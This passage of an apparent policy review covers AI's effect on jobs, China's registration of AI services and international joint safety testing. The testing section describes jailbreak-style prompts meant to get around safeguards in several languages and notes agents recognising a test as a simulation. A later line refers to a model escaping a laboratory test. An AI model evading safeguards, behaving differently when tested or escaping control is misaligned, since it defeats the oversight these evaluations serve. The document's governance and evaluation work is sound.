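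Layoff reports can also omit jobs lost to AI. If the same company doesn't replace the 100 people as they leave over the next three years, it has no layoff to report, even though the chatbot now does their work. Even a perfect account of the 100 jobs would cover only one firm, leaving out the rival that lost customers and any jobs that lower prices or new products created elsewhere.

A better form would require facts that officials could check. In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Challenger and the labour data company Lightcast advise employers that a plan that attributes job cuts to AI should name the work AI changes. California's new layoff law, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, takes a similar approach. The statute, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), applies when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial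 part". The employer must state how many jobs it is automating, in which occupations and places, which functions the technology will take over and what type of system it is.

An employer that falsely blames AI would have to name a system and the tasks it performs, which should make the excuse riskier. The requirement will not help much with employers that keep quiet about AI, since they decide whether its part was "substantial". The law also gives the state no new power to inspect a company's systems.

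### Layoff counts and the national figures

Employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, 71% more than in October, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. They attributed 28% of the cuts to AI and a third to market and economic conditions (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026).

Official statistics show that US employment fell by 6,000 in November, when economists had expected a gain of around 90,000. The unemployment rate also fell, to 4.0%, because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). In a research note quoted by Rainey, the economist Carl Weinberg called the jobs report "awesomely strong", arguing that most people who wanted a job already had one.

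Subtracting one set of figures from the other would be wrong, because the official figure is the net change after all hiring and departures in the country, while Challenger counts planned cuts, some of which take years. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, the most of any industry. That month Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, so many of those people probably still had their jobs at the time of the official count. Manufacturing as a whole gained 13,000 jobs in November, which Rainey attributes partly to investment in AI.

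Challenger's count of job cuts attributed to AI also varies sharply from month to month. The Chinese financial site 中财网, in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), gives the November total as 20,992, more than 16 times October's. A few large announcements can produce such a jump without a comparable change in AI's ability to replace workers.

Over the whole year, cuts attributed to AI rose by 160%, while all announced cuts fell by 41%, to 692,510. More than half of that fall came from government, which had cut heavily in 2025. The economy added an average of 71,000 jobs a month in 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). That is slow by recent standards, but the economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that, with almost no net immigration, even the last three months' average of 47,000 was enough to keep unemployment from rising.

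These totals make a large wave of job losses from AI unlikely so far, but they cannot rule out serious harm to a smaller group. People who give up looking for work are no longer counted as unemployed, and a bad year for new graduates in a few occupations hardly changes a national total. Researchers need records of individual workers to find such effects.

### Young workers in American payroll data

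The best-known evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million US workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups ranked by exposure, meaning how much language models could help with or take over their tasks.

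They found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had also grown by 10%. This gap was 15% in July 2025. There was no comparable gap among older workers.

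The gap comes from less hiring. Young workers in exposed jobs did not leave or lose those jobs at a higher rate than before, so their employers may have had no layoffs to report.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for the mechanism using the Anthropic Economic Index, which contains published data on the use of Claude. Anthropic matches queries to the tasks in each occupation and sorts them by whether Claude does the task for the user or helps the user do it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where Claude mostly did the task, while employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers, in occupations where it mostly helped.

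This is a rare case of linking usage data to outcomes, which Ziosi and colleagues listed as an unsolved problem. The link is loose because it matches occupations, not firms. Usage data from one AI company also leave out its competitors' customers and everyone who doesn't use AI. They show that many people ask Claude to write code, but not whether an employer hired fewer programmers as a result.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they have not shown that AI caused the gap. Exposed and unexposed jobs were already following somewhat different trends before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations.

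Education is the most serious complication. In a longer-running sample, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates reduces the gap to 9 points, and also controlling for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The payroll data cannot show whether the market for new graduates weakened because of AI or for other reasons. If AI weakened it, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

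### Linked surveys and tax records in Denmark

Danish researchers could check whether the firms that adopted AI were the ones that changed, which the ADP study could not do. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) worked with Statistics Denmark, the national statistical office, to survey workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and teachers. They invited 115,000 people through the digital mailbox that every Dane has. About 25,000 in 7,000 workplaces answered the latest round, in late 2024.

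Statistics Denmark then linked each answer to the tax authorities' monthly records of pay, hours and occupation. Humlum and Vestergaard compared people who used chatbots with people who did not, before and after ChatGPT appeared. They made the same comparison between workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and workplaces that did not.

By December 2024, chatbot use had made no measurable difference to earnings or hours, even for people who used chatbots every day. The estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2%. The work itself had changed more. About 17% of users in workplaces that promoted chatbots had taken on new tasks because of them, such as checking AI output, and many teachers now spent time detecting AI-written homework. Users were also somewhat more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster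 than other workers'.

Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI had also fallen in Denmark, but no more in workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than in others. This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the decline, because if chatbots were replacing junior staff, the decline should have been larger in the workplaces that encouraged chatbot use.

### Why the studies disagree

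Timing explains part of the difference. The Danish records end in December 2024 and the American ones in June 2026, and AI agents improved greatly in the 18 months between. Timing cannot be the whole explanation, because the American gap had already reached 15% by July 2025.

The studies also answer different questions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations, so anything else that hurt programmers and customer service staff after 2022 could look like an effect of AI. Humlum and Vestergaard compare adopters with non-adopters, so they would miss anything that affected both. For example, a firm without chatbots might stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to improve, or because it is losing business to a firm that uses chatbots. The two groups also differ less than their labels suggest, because about 40% of workers had used chatbots even where their employer did not promote them.

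Other evidence does not settle the question. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study by Tucker that uses US government records and finds fewer early-career hires, and one by Hyman and colleagues that finds tentative signs of more layoffs among AI-exposed graduates in California. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a survey by Yotzov and colleagues of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Many of those firms used AI, but few saw much effect on employment.

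Entry-level hiring in occupations exposed to AI has very probably weakened, and AI may well be one of the causes, but nobody has yet measured how much of the decline it explains. The most useful next step would be to repeat the Danish study with records up to 2026.

### Who collects the data, and what they can demand

Denmark's advantage is largely administrative. One office can survey a worker about AI and match the answers to that person's tax records. American data are more scattered. The Census Bureau surveys firms, the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the monthly job figures, and ADP, a private company, holds the most timely records by age and occupation.

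At a Senate hearing in July 2026, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus think tank suggested two ways to improve the data, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). Statisticians could link firms' survey answers to their actual hiring and wages, and employers could add each worker's occupation to the wage records they already file. Officials could then use public data to repeat both the ADP study and the Danish one.

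The hearing concerned the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, a bill by Republican senator Jim Banks that Democratic senator John Hickenlooper supports. It would create an AI Workforce Research Hub in the Labor Department, let the department hire AI experts and add questions about AI to federal surveys. Companies could choose whether to share data on their use of AI, but they would have to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff.

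Britain set up a government unit on AI and the future of work in January 2026 to track the effects on jobs. The Office for National Statistics has stronger legal power to collect data than the unit does, because the Statistics of Trade Act 1947 obliges businesses to answer its surveys.

In the United States, most of the new legal duties concern layoffs:

| Law or bill | What employers must report, or would have to | Status in December 2026 |
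|---|---|---|
| New York's layoff notice | Whether automation contributed, and which technology | In use since March 2025 |
| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 | Whether the layoffs are related to AI or other technological change | In force since October 2026 |
| California's SB 951 | The jobs and functions the employer is automating, and the type of system | Signed, in force from July 2027 |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | AI-related layoffs, by companies and federal agencies, to the Labor Department | Before Congress since 2025, with a House version since June 2026 |
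| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff | Before Congress, with a Senate hearing in July 2026 |

The two federal bills have sponsors from both parties, but they will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them. The Clarity Act would do more than New York's form because the Labor Department would compile the answers into a public national report. The report would still rely on each employer's own explanation.

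All five collect information about layoffs, but the American evidence suggests that the main change is in hiring. An earlier draft of California's SB 951 would have required employers to tell the state when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law instead requires the state's Employment Development Department to report on AI and hiring by January 2028, and that report may recommend such a notice.

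Requiring companies to give notice when they stop hiring would be harder to enforce than requiring notice of layoffs, because a layoff happens to particular people on a particular date, whereas a company can always say that it may hire again next year. Adding occupations to wage records would avoid this problem, because officials could see that a firm had stopped hiring junior programmers without having to ask the firm first.

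## China's registration and supervision of AI services

Companies in China must file AI services with the state before offering them to the public, and must accept supervision after launch. The government therefore has a list of permitted services, whereas American officials have to estimate from surveys how widely firms use AI. The main authority is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. Its register of generative AI services, which produce text, images, audio or video, had 1,245 entries on 31 October 2026, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026). About 602 million people in China were using generative AI by December 2025, according to *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users* (Cao, 2026).

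### One kind of service at a time

China has no general AI law. One has been in the government's legislative plan since 2023, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes. In July 2026 the state planning commission said it would speed up the work, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). Meanwhile, regulators have written separate rules for each new kind of service, which Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026) trace in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*. These are the main ones for a chatbot:

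| In force since | Rules on | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Recommendation algorithms | Software that ranks, recommends, filters or generates content for users, such as a short-video feed |
| January 2023 | "Deep synthesis" | Generated text, voices, images and virtual people |
| August 2023 | Generative AI services | Chatbots and other generative services open to the public |
| September 2025 | Labelling | AI-generated text, images, audio and video |
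| July 2026 | Human-like interaction | AI companions and other services that offer continuing emotional contact |

Newer rules add to the older ones, so an AI companion may have to comply with all five.

### How a chatbot gets onto the register

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require a security assessment and a filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The phrase has no official definition, but Pi, Li and Singh (2026) found in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* that in practice it covers every AI service open to the public.

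A company offering a generative AI service must file its algorithm with the national Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and the service itself through the CAC's provincial office, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*. For the algorithm filing, the company names a responsible employee, describes the product and its protections for young people, and assesses its own security on an official template. For the service filing, it also submits its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Provincial officials then test the model and consult the company, often over several rounds, though Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for this part of the process. Beijing's officials say they have cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced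 to 2 months* (2026).

If the chatbot passes, it gets a filing number and is listed in the public register. Foreign companies go through the same process. According to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), Apple had completed it for its AI features on tablets and laptops by early November.

A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model needs only a simpler registration with the local office. There were 955 such apps at the end of October. Apps already on the market must display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number. This gives the authorities some of the integration data that Stein and colleagues wanted governments to collect. If a model proves faulty, officials can look up many of the public apps that depend on it.

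The register grew from 64 services in December 2023 to 302 a year later, according to *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025). By the end of 2025 it had 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries in the separate algorithm register in November 2025, but these include recommendation feeds and technical services for other companies, and one product may need several entries.

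### Duties after launch

The 2023 measures make a company responsible for what its chatbot writes, much as if the company had published the text. If the company finds illegal content, it must stop the chatbot from producing it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. If a user is doing something illegal, the company must warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep the records and report the activity. It must also protect users' data, try to prevent minors from becoming addicted, and run a complaints system.

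China's reporting duty is triggered by illegal content and must be met "promptly", whereas the EU's is triggered by serious harm and has deadlines set in days. A benefits chatbot that wrongly tells part-time workers they cannot claim could do a lot of damage without producing anything clearly illegal. But the Chinese measures also ban "fake and harmful information", which an official could probably interpret broadly enough to cover the mistake.

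Since September 2025, China has required AI-generated content to carry both a label that people can see and a machine-readable label in the file's metadata. A screenshot usually loses the metadata label. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* nonetheless judges that China's rules cover what AI produces "more completely than any other regime".

Officials can inspect a service after launch and require the company to explain its training data and algorithms and provide technical help. The company must also report changes to its filing within ten working days, which should help officials track model updates that New York's yearly audits can miss. But the CAC's notice for September and October 2026 records a change to only one filed service. Developers update their models far more often than that, so most updates either do not count as changes or go unreported. The CAC may therefore not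 know when a filed chatbot's behaviour has changed.

### National offices, provincial offices and ministries

The national CAC coordinates the system. Its rules on deep synthesis, *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), assign supervision to the telecoms ministry and the police within their own fields, and divide it the same way at local level. Seven national authorities issued the 2023 measures together, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). These measures also give roles to departments for education, science, broadcasting and the press.

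Provincial offices handle most dealings with companies, and their workloads are uneven. Beijing had about 30% of the country's filed models in January 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial* (2026). Local governments also want AI companies to succeed. Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen pays up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm. Subsidies encourage companies to register, but they also give a city a reason to want filings approved.

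App stores do some of the checking. Huawei's store, for example, now checks whether AI apps have filings and labels. Stores are legally required to make such checks for AI companions and to act on any violation they find, for instance by refusing or removing the app.

### Companion chatbots

The 2026 rules on human-like interaction go further than earlier rules in monitoring a service's effects on its users. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), companies may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives. They must make clear that the companion is a machine. After every two hours of continuous use, they must show a reminder to users who seem dependent. If a user appears suicidal, the company must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

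A company must send the provincial office a safety assessment before launch, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment covers users' ages, how long they use the service, and how the company handles crises and complaints. Provincial officials review the assessments once a year and share them with other departments, under Article 22 as translated by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026). Few regulators elsewhere routinely receive such information.

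The rules exclude work assistants, question-answering services and customer service bots, unless these offer continuing emotional contact. Zhang (2026), in *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”*, objects that people can also become dependent on general chatbots, and asks how companies are supposed to apply a ban on pleasing users too much. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026) criticise the definitions and the single criterion for identifying vulnerable users. They want the rules to consider mental health as well, because otherwise a healthy 70-year-old gets special protection while a severely depressed 30-year-old does not, at least until there is a crisis.

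*人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (Guo, 2026) reports that even a supporter of the supervision, Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, called for more detailed measures and better cooperation between departments.

### Agents and advanced models

The CAC had already removed some agents in 2026 when *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concluded that October that the Chinese regime reached agents "not at all", so the conclusion was slightly too strong. But Chinese platforms also use the word "agent" for chatbot characters, and the published cases concern pornographic pictures and conversations, not actions such as making a payment.

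On 6 November the industry ministry published a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices with preinstalled agents. As Zhou (2026) explains in *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理*, the notice calls for risk assessments, tests before a device may connect to the network, and controls on the permissions an agent can use. Experts must assess plans for online upgrades before users receive the upgrades. App developers are to declare whether agents may operate their apps. The notice therefore covers an agent that comes with a phone and orders a taxi, but it does not seem to cover one that a company runs on its own servers.

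That month 20 organisations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, also launched a voluntary convention on trust and connections between AI agents, according to Science and Technology Daily's *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026).

The filing system has a larger gap for models that have not been released. The 2023 measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. If a Chinese model escaped from a laboratory test, as OpenAI's did, the measures would probably not apply, although computer intrusion laws might. The exemption would probably also cover an employer that scores CVs with its own model, so the measures' ban on age discrimination would do little to help the older applicants in the earlier example.

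Two newer measures partly fill the gap. A 2025 national standard requires companies to monitor a model's output and manage its risks after launch. Ethics rules from March 2026 also cover development and require expert review of some high-risk work. But the high-risk work that Latham & Watkins describe affects people's behaviour, emotions or health, which is a different danger from a model breaking into someone's servers.

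### The 2026 campaign

The CAC enforces many of its rules through campaigns, in which provincial offices and platforms concentrate on a few problems for some months. A campaign against abuses of AI began in April 2026. Its first phase targeted unfiled models, weak content filters, missing labels and data poisoning, in which someone plants misleading material for models to absorb. The second dealt with false information, impersonation, violent or vulgar content and harm to minors. The CAC's July report (2026) and its September report (2026) give these totals:

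| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal or prohibited items removed | More than 6 million | More than 5.61 million |
| Accounts penalised | More than 26,000 | More than 49,000 |
| Services acted against | More than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products | More than 2,400 websites and apps |

The system can remove a great deal quickly, but the totals are poor evidence that AI has become safer because they don't include how much harmful material remained, how often officials or platforms removed something lawful, or how many people appealed. They also combine very different cases, which in September included fake disaster footage and sexual content that could harm minors, but also AI parodies of classic novels such as *Journey to the West*.

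Fines under the companion rules are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when a violation has harmed someone's life or health. The heavier penalty is suspension of the service, which officials can order under the 2023 measures if a company refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. Some cases also reach the criminal courts. In January, a court heard an appeal in what that month's Merits & Tree bulletin calls the first case of an AI service provider sentenced over obscene content.

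A draft revision of China's general rules for internet services would create a list of serious offenders whom authorities could bar from the industry, according to CCTV News' *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026). The list is meant to stop companies from getting around a ban by reopening under another name.

### What outsiders can check

The strongest argument for the filing system is that it gives officials early information about AI companies. DeepSeek, for example, first appeared in the algorithm register in June 2024, seven months before it released the model that made it famous. A company's entry does not ensure that officials understand its next model, but it gives them a named contact and a file to start from.

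The government also uses these powers for political censorship. Chatbots must avoid content "harming the nation's image", as well as terrorism and obscenity, and companies must include their blocked keywords in the filing. Companies must also report users who break the law, so a system that protects people from a chatbot can also expose them to the police. Users have no public list where they can check why a chatbot did not answer a political question.

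The public can see very little of what companies submit. The published record of an algorithm gives its name, category, purpose and registration number, along with the company and product, in Word files that readers have to download and combine. Pi and colleagues compared this with Britain's register of government algorithms, which is searchable and far more detailed. But the British register had only about 80 records by 2025, nobody verifies them, and departments that fail to file face no penalty. The Chinese system covers companies, so it does not provide similar information about the government's own algorithms.

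Pi and colleagues worked from public documents and could not observe how Chinese officials verify filings, or whether they have enough staff and expertise to do so. A chatbot with a filing number has completed the process, but outsiders cannot tell how difficult it was to pass.

Some independent checks are still possible. In July the newspaper *Southern Metropolis Daily* began publishing tests of AI social apps and chatbots before and after the companion rules took effect. *今起施行，拟人不替代人！创意海报带你读懂AI拟人化新规* (Zhang and Cai, 2026) describes these tests. Researchers could also take a random sample of popular apps, as Wright and colleagues did with New York employers, and look for the model names, filing numbers and content labels that the law requires. They would need the CAC's own records of complaints and repairs to find out whether the system makes companies correct faults faster.

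## Joint testing and shared incident reports between governments

AI companies sell the same product in many countries, but an authority usually sees only what happens in its own. Governments have begun to cooperate through a network of AI institutes that test models together, a common form for reporting AI incidents, and a public account of companies' safety practices. Taking part in any of these is voluntary, and none gives a regulator the right to see another country's files.

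### The network of AI institutes

Ten government institutes and offices founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. They came from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In their mission statement, the members planned to cooperate on research, testing and the interpretation of test results, and promised to help other countries take part (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Members would share their own test results "as appropriate". The statement does not mention reports of harm from systems in use.

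A year later the network dropped "safety" from its name. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The US member, CAISI, hosted the San Diego meeting that confirmed the change. In February, CAISI's parent agency, NIST (2026), wrote that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

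The new name fits the network's work. In 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance for independent evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guidance covers how to define the purpose of a test, choose a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), get the best performance out of a model and keep results comparable. Members plan to turn to AI agents next.

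### What the joint tests found

In the first joint test, in October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean staff ran three benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and compared how their choice of settings affected the results, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. NIST notes that the members knew at least two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal much about the model, but they mainly wanted to learn how to test together.

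In early 2025 the network asked whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore's institute tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts concerned crime, privacy and intellectual property, and some were written to get around the models' safeguards. Staff from the member institutes then judged the answers in languages they knew.

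On average, they accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages did slightly worse than English, by at most about 10% to 15%. Tricks were the biggest weakness, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave an acceptable answer to only about half of them. On privacy, however, English did worse than the best other language, by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other.

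A third model graded the answers, and its grades differed from the human judges' on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of those in Telugu, a language of southern India. It often passed answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful help. In one case, a user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked about running a DNA test on it. The tested model's answer mentioned legal and ethical concerns but also explained what such a test requires. The third model passed this answer, but the human judge failed it.

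National law also affected the results. Canada's institute judged the Cantonese answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has been out of copyright since 2016. A prompt meant to tempt the models into infringing Eliot's copyright therefore asked for something legal. The same prompt would still have worked as intended in Britain, where copyright lasts for 70 years after an author's death. Countries that share test questions may therefore need to grade the answers differently.

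The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. Depending on the language, one model passed 33% to 57% of the tasks and the other 14% to 35%. These rates are far below those for chatbots in the previous exercise, but the models and tasks were different. Agents also failed if they could not complete a harmless task, so the low scores partly reflect limited ability. Some agents identified their environment as a simulation. The AI judges' verdicts differed from people's on 15% to 41% of the tasks, depending on the judge and the language.

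Britain led the part on hacking. Its institute, the EU AI Office and Australia gave two open models the same security puzzles and varied one setting at a time. Most settings made little difference, and doubling the amount of text a model could work through brought almost no improvement. The choice of benchmark mattered most. On the easier of the two benchmarks, each model had mixed results on about half of the puzzles, solving them on some attempts and failing on others. Two institutes that each ran the test once could therefore get different results for the same model even if neither made a mistake.

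Seah and colleagues describe differences between languages, settings and human judges, but do not rank countries. That is sensible, because some judges marked every case as a pass or a fail, while others more readily marked cases as impossible to assess. The judges also had to decide whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name, and privacy laws could well differ on this.

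Some members of the network have more control over its tests than others. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) analysed all three exercises and found that the institutes leading an exercise always ran the models themselves. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent test, but Singapore ran them. Neither Kenya nor Canada is documented as having run the models in any exercise, so wealth alone does not explain which members do. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili, but they used scoring methods that Singapore had designed.

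An institute must be able to rerun a test after the joint exercise ends to check whether the next version of a product is safer. The United States took no part in the agent test, and Adan and colleagues found no later joint exercise that the network had published by November 2026.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is one of the network's best-equipped members, but it depends on developers' consent. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart had limited access to OpenAI's o1 model. They ran separate but complementary tests and gave OpenAI their findings before the model's public release, according to NIST. *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) reported that the two institutes also tested an Anthropic model together.

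UK AISI cannot fine developers or force them to hand over a model, delay a release or correct a product already in use. Hersey saw signs in 2024 that the British government was moving away from requiring developers to submit their models for testing. The EU AI Office, which belongs to the same network, can demand access and impose fines. If British testers found a serious fault in a model on sale in Europe, their most useful step might be to tell the AI Office. The network's mission statement leaves that decision to the testers.

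UK AISI has more freedom when it works with public data, as it did when it tracked tools for AI agents. That project is closer to monitoring AI in use than any of the network's joint tests, which all took place in artificial settings. Korea and Singapore also came closer to real use when they tested whether agents leaked sensitive data during customer service and office work, as Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes. But even a realistic test does not measure how often real customers' data leak.

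### The OECD's incident form

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, has designed a common form for reports of actual harm. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not is an AI hazard.

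To design the form, Perset and colleagues collected 88 possible questions from four existing sources, including an international portal for product recalls. They kept 29 and made seven of them compulsory:

| | What the form asks for |
|---|---|
| Compulsory | Title, description, how AI was involved, who is reporting, supporting material, severity, type of harm |
| Optional (examples) | Date, country, product name and version, developer or deployer, number of people affected, industry, steps to reproduce the incident, action taken |

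Because the form has so few compulsory questions, almost anyone can file a report, including a patient who has no idea which model an app uses. But a valid report can leave out the product, its maker, and where and when the harm happened, which an official needs to know to work out whether two reports concern the same fault. Countries that adopt the form may make more questions compulsory, and they would have good reason to do so for companies, which know their own products.

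The OECD form also leaves most of the system around it to each country. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine reporting systems in other safety-critical industries and identifies seven design choices, including who must report, whether they can stay anonymous and what happens after they report. The OECD form suits both compulsory and voluntary reporting, and it gives no guidance on correcting a fault. One country could investigate every serious report while another using the same form only files them.

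### An incident monitor built on news

The OECD also runs a public AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, but its data come from the news and not yet from completed forms. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service analyses more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. OpenAI models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. Another model reads three articles about each incident or hazard and fills in details such as the country, the type of harm and its severity.

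The methodology gives two different figures for the number of incidents and hazards found each day, about 10 and 30. The OECD does not independently verify the news stories. It is developing a way for people to submit reports and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions, which would bring in cases that newspapers miss.

*AI incidents analysis and trends*, written by the monitor's developers, says that policymakers and researchers around the world use the monitor. It found that reported incidents were rising but made up a stable share of all AI-related news events. If AI-related events doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 a day and incidents doubled from 10 to 20, the share would stay at 1%, but people might have suffered twice as much harm, or journalists might just have written twice as much about AI. As with crash reports, officials would also need to measure how much AI is used.

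Coverage also follows journalists' interests. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the stories into 14 themes and finds that, relative to the others, some gain attention, some lose it and some come and go. A theme can disappear from the news without becoming less harmful. The monitor is useful for noticing a new kind of harm, such as a novel type of fraud, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether a country's AI is getting safer.

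### What companies report under the Hiroshima Process

The Hiroshima AI Process of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. Since February 2025, companies have been able to use a reporting framework to answer questions about how they follow the code's 11 actions. The topics include risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Companies can explain how they handle reports of harm, but they cannot file such reports through the framework.

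The first responses, from 19 companies, appeared in April 2025, according to the *Reporting Framework* page of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed submissions from 20 organisations, although the framework's own page gives a total of 25 reports for the first round. The participants included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The OECD (2025) found that many were using more sophisticated ways to find risks, such as attacking their own models or using AI to examine a model's behaviour.

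MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025) reports that larger developers tended to have more advanced methods for assessing risks to society as a whole, while smaller ones concentrated on specific risks and shared information directly in contracts with their clients. A warning in a contract may help the client, but regulators and the client's customers will probably never see it.

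Companies also said that preparing a report had helped them internally, plausibly because it required asking each department what it does. But the companies volunteered and described their own work, and those with weak precautions had little reason to take part. The review is therefore better evidence of what careful companies consider good practice than of what the industry usually does. A second version of the framework also invites deployers, such as hospitals and employers, to report.

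### One fault in three countries

Suppose an American company runs a chatbot on one of the most advanced models, and the chatbot tells people to take twice the safe dose of a common heart medicine. Within a month, one user in France, one in California and one in Britain suffer lasting organ damage. All three complain to the company.

| Where | Who the company must tell | Definition that applies | Deadline |
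|---|---|---|---|
| France | The EU AI Office | Serious harm to a person's health | 15 days if the company signed the EU's code of practice, otherwise "without undue delay" |
| California | Nobody under its law on advanced AI | A "critical safety incident", which one injury from bad advice is not | None |
| Britain | Nobody under a general AI law, because it has none | None | None |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act would not help in France while the high-risk rules are postponed. New York's law will not close the US gap either, because its final version uses California's definition, as Sidhu and colleagues note in their 2026 review of open problems in incident governance.

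Other authorities might hear of the harm by chance. A doctor could report the overdose to a medicines regulator, but the report might name only the medicine. The OECD's monitor would count each injury as an incident if a newspaper wrote about it. It adds articles to an existing event for only four days, and treats later ones as a probable new event. If newspapers reported the French case in March and the British case in May, the monitor could well list two unrelated incidents. The company may be the only organisation that knows about all three patients.

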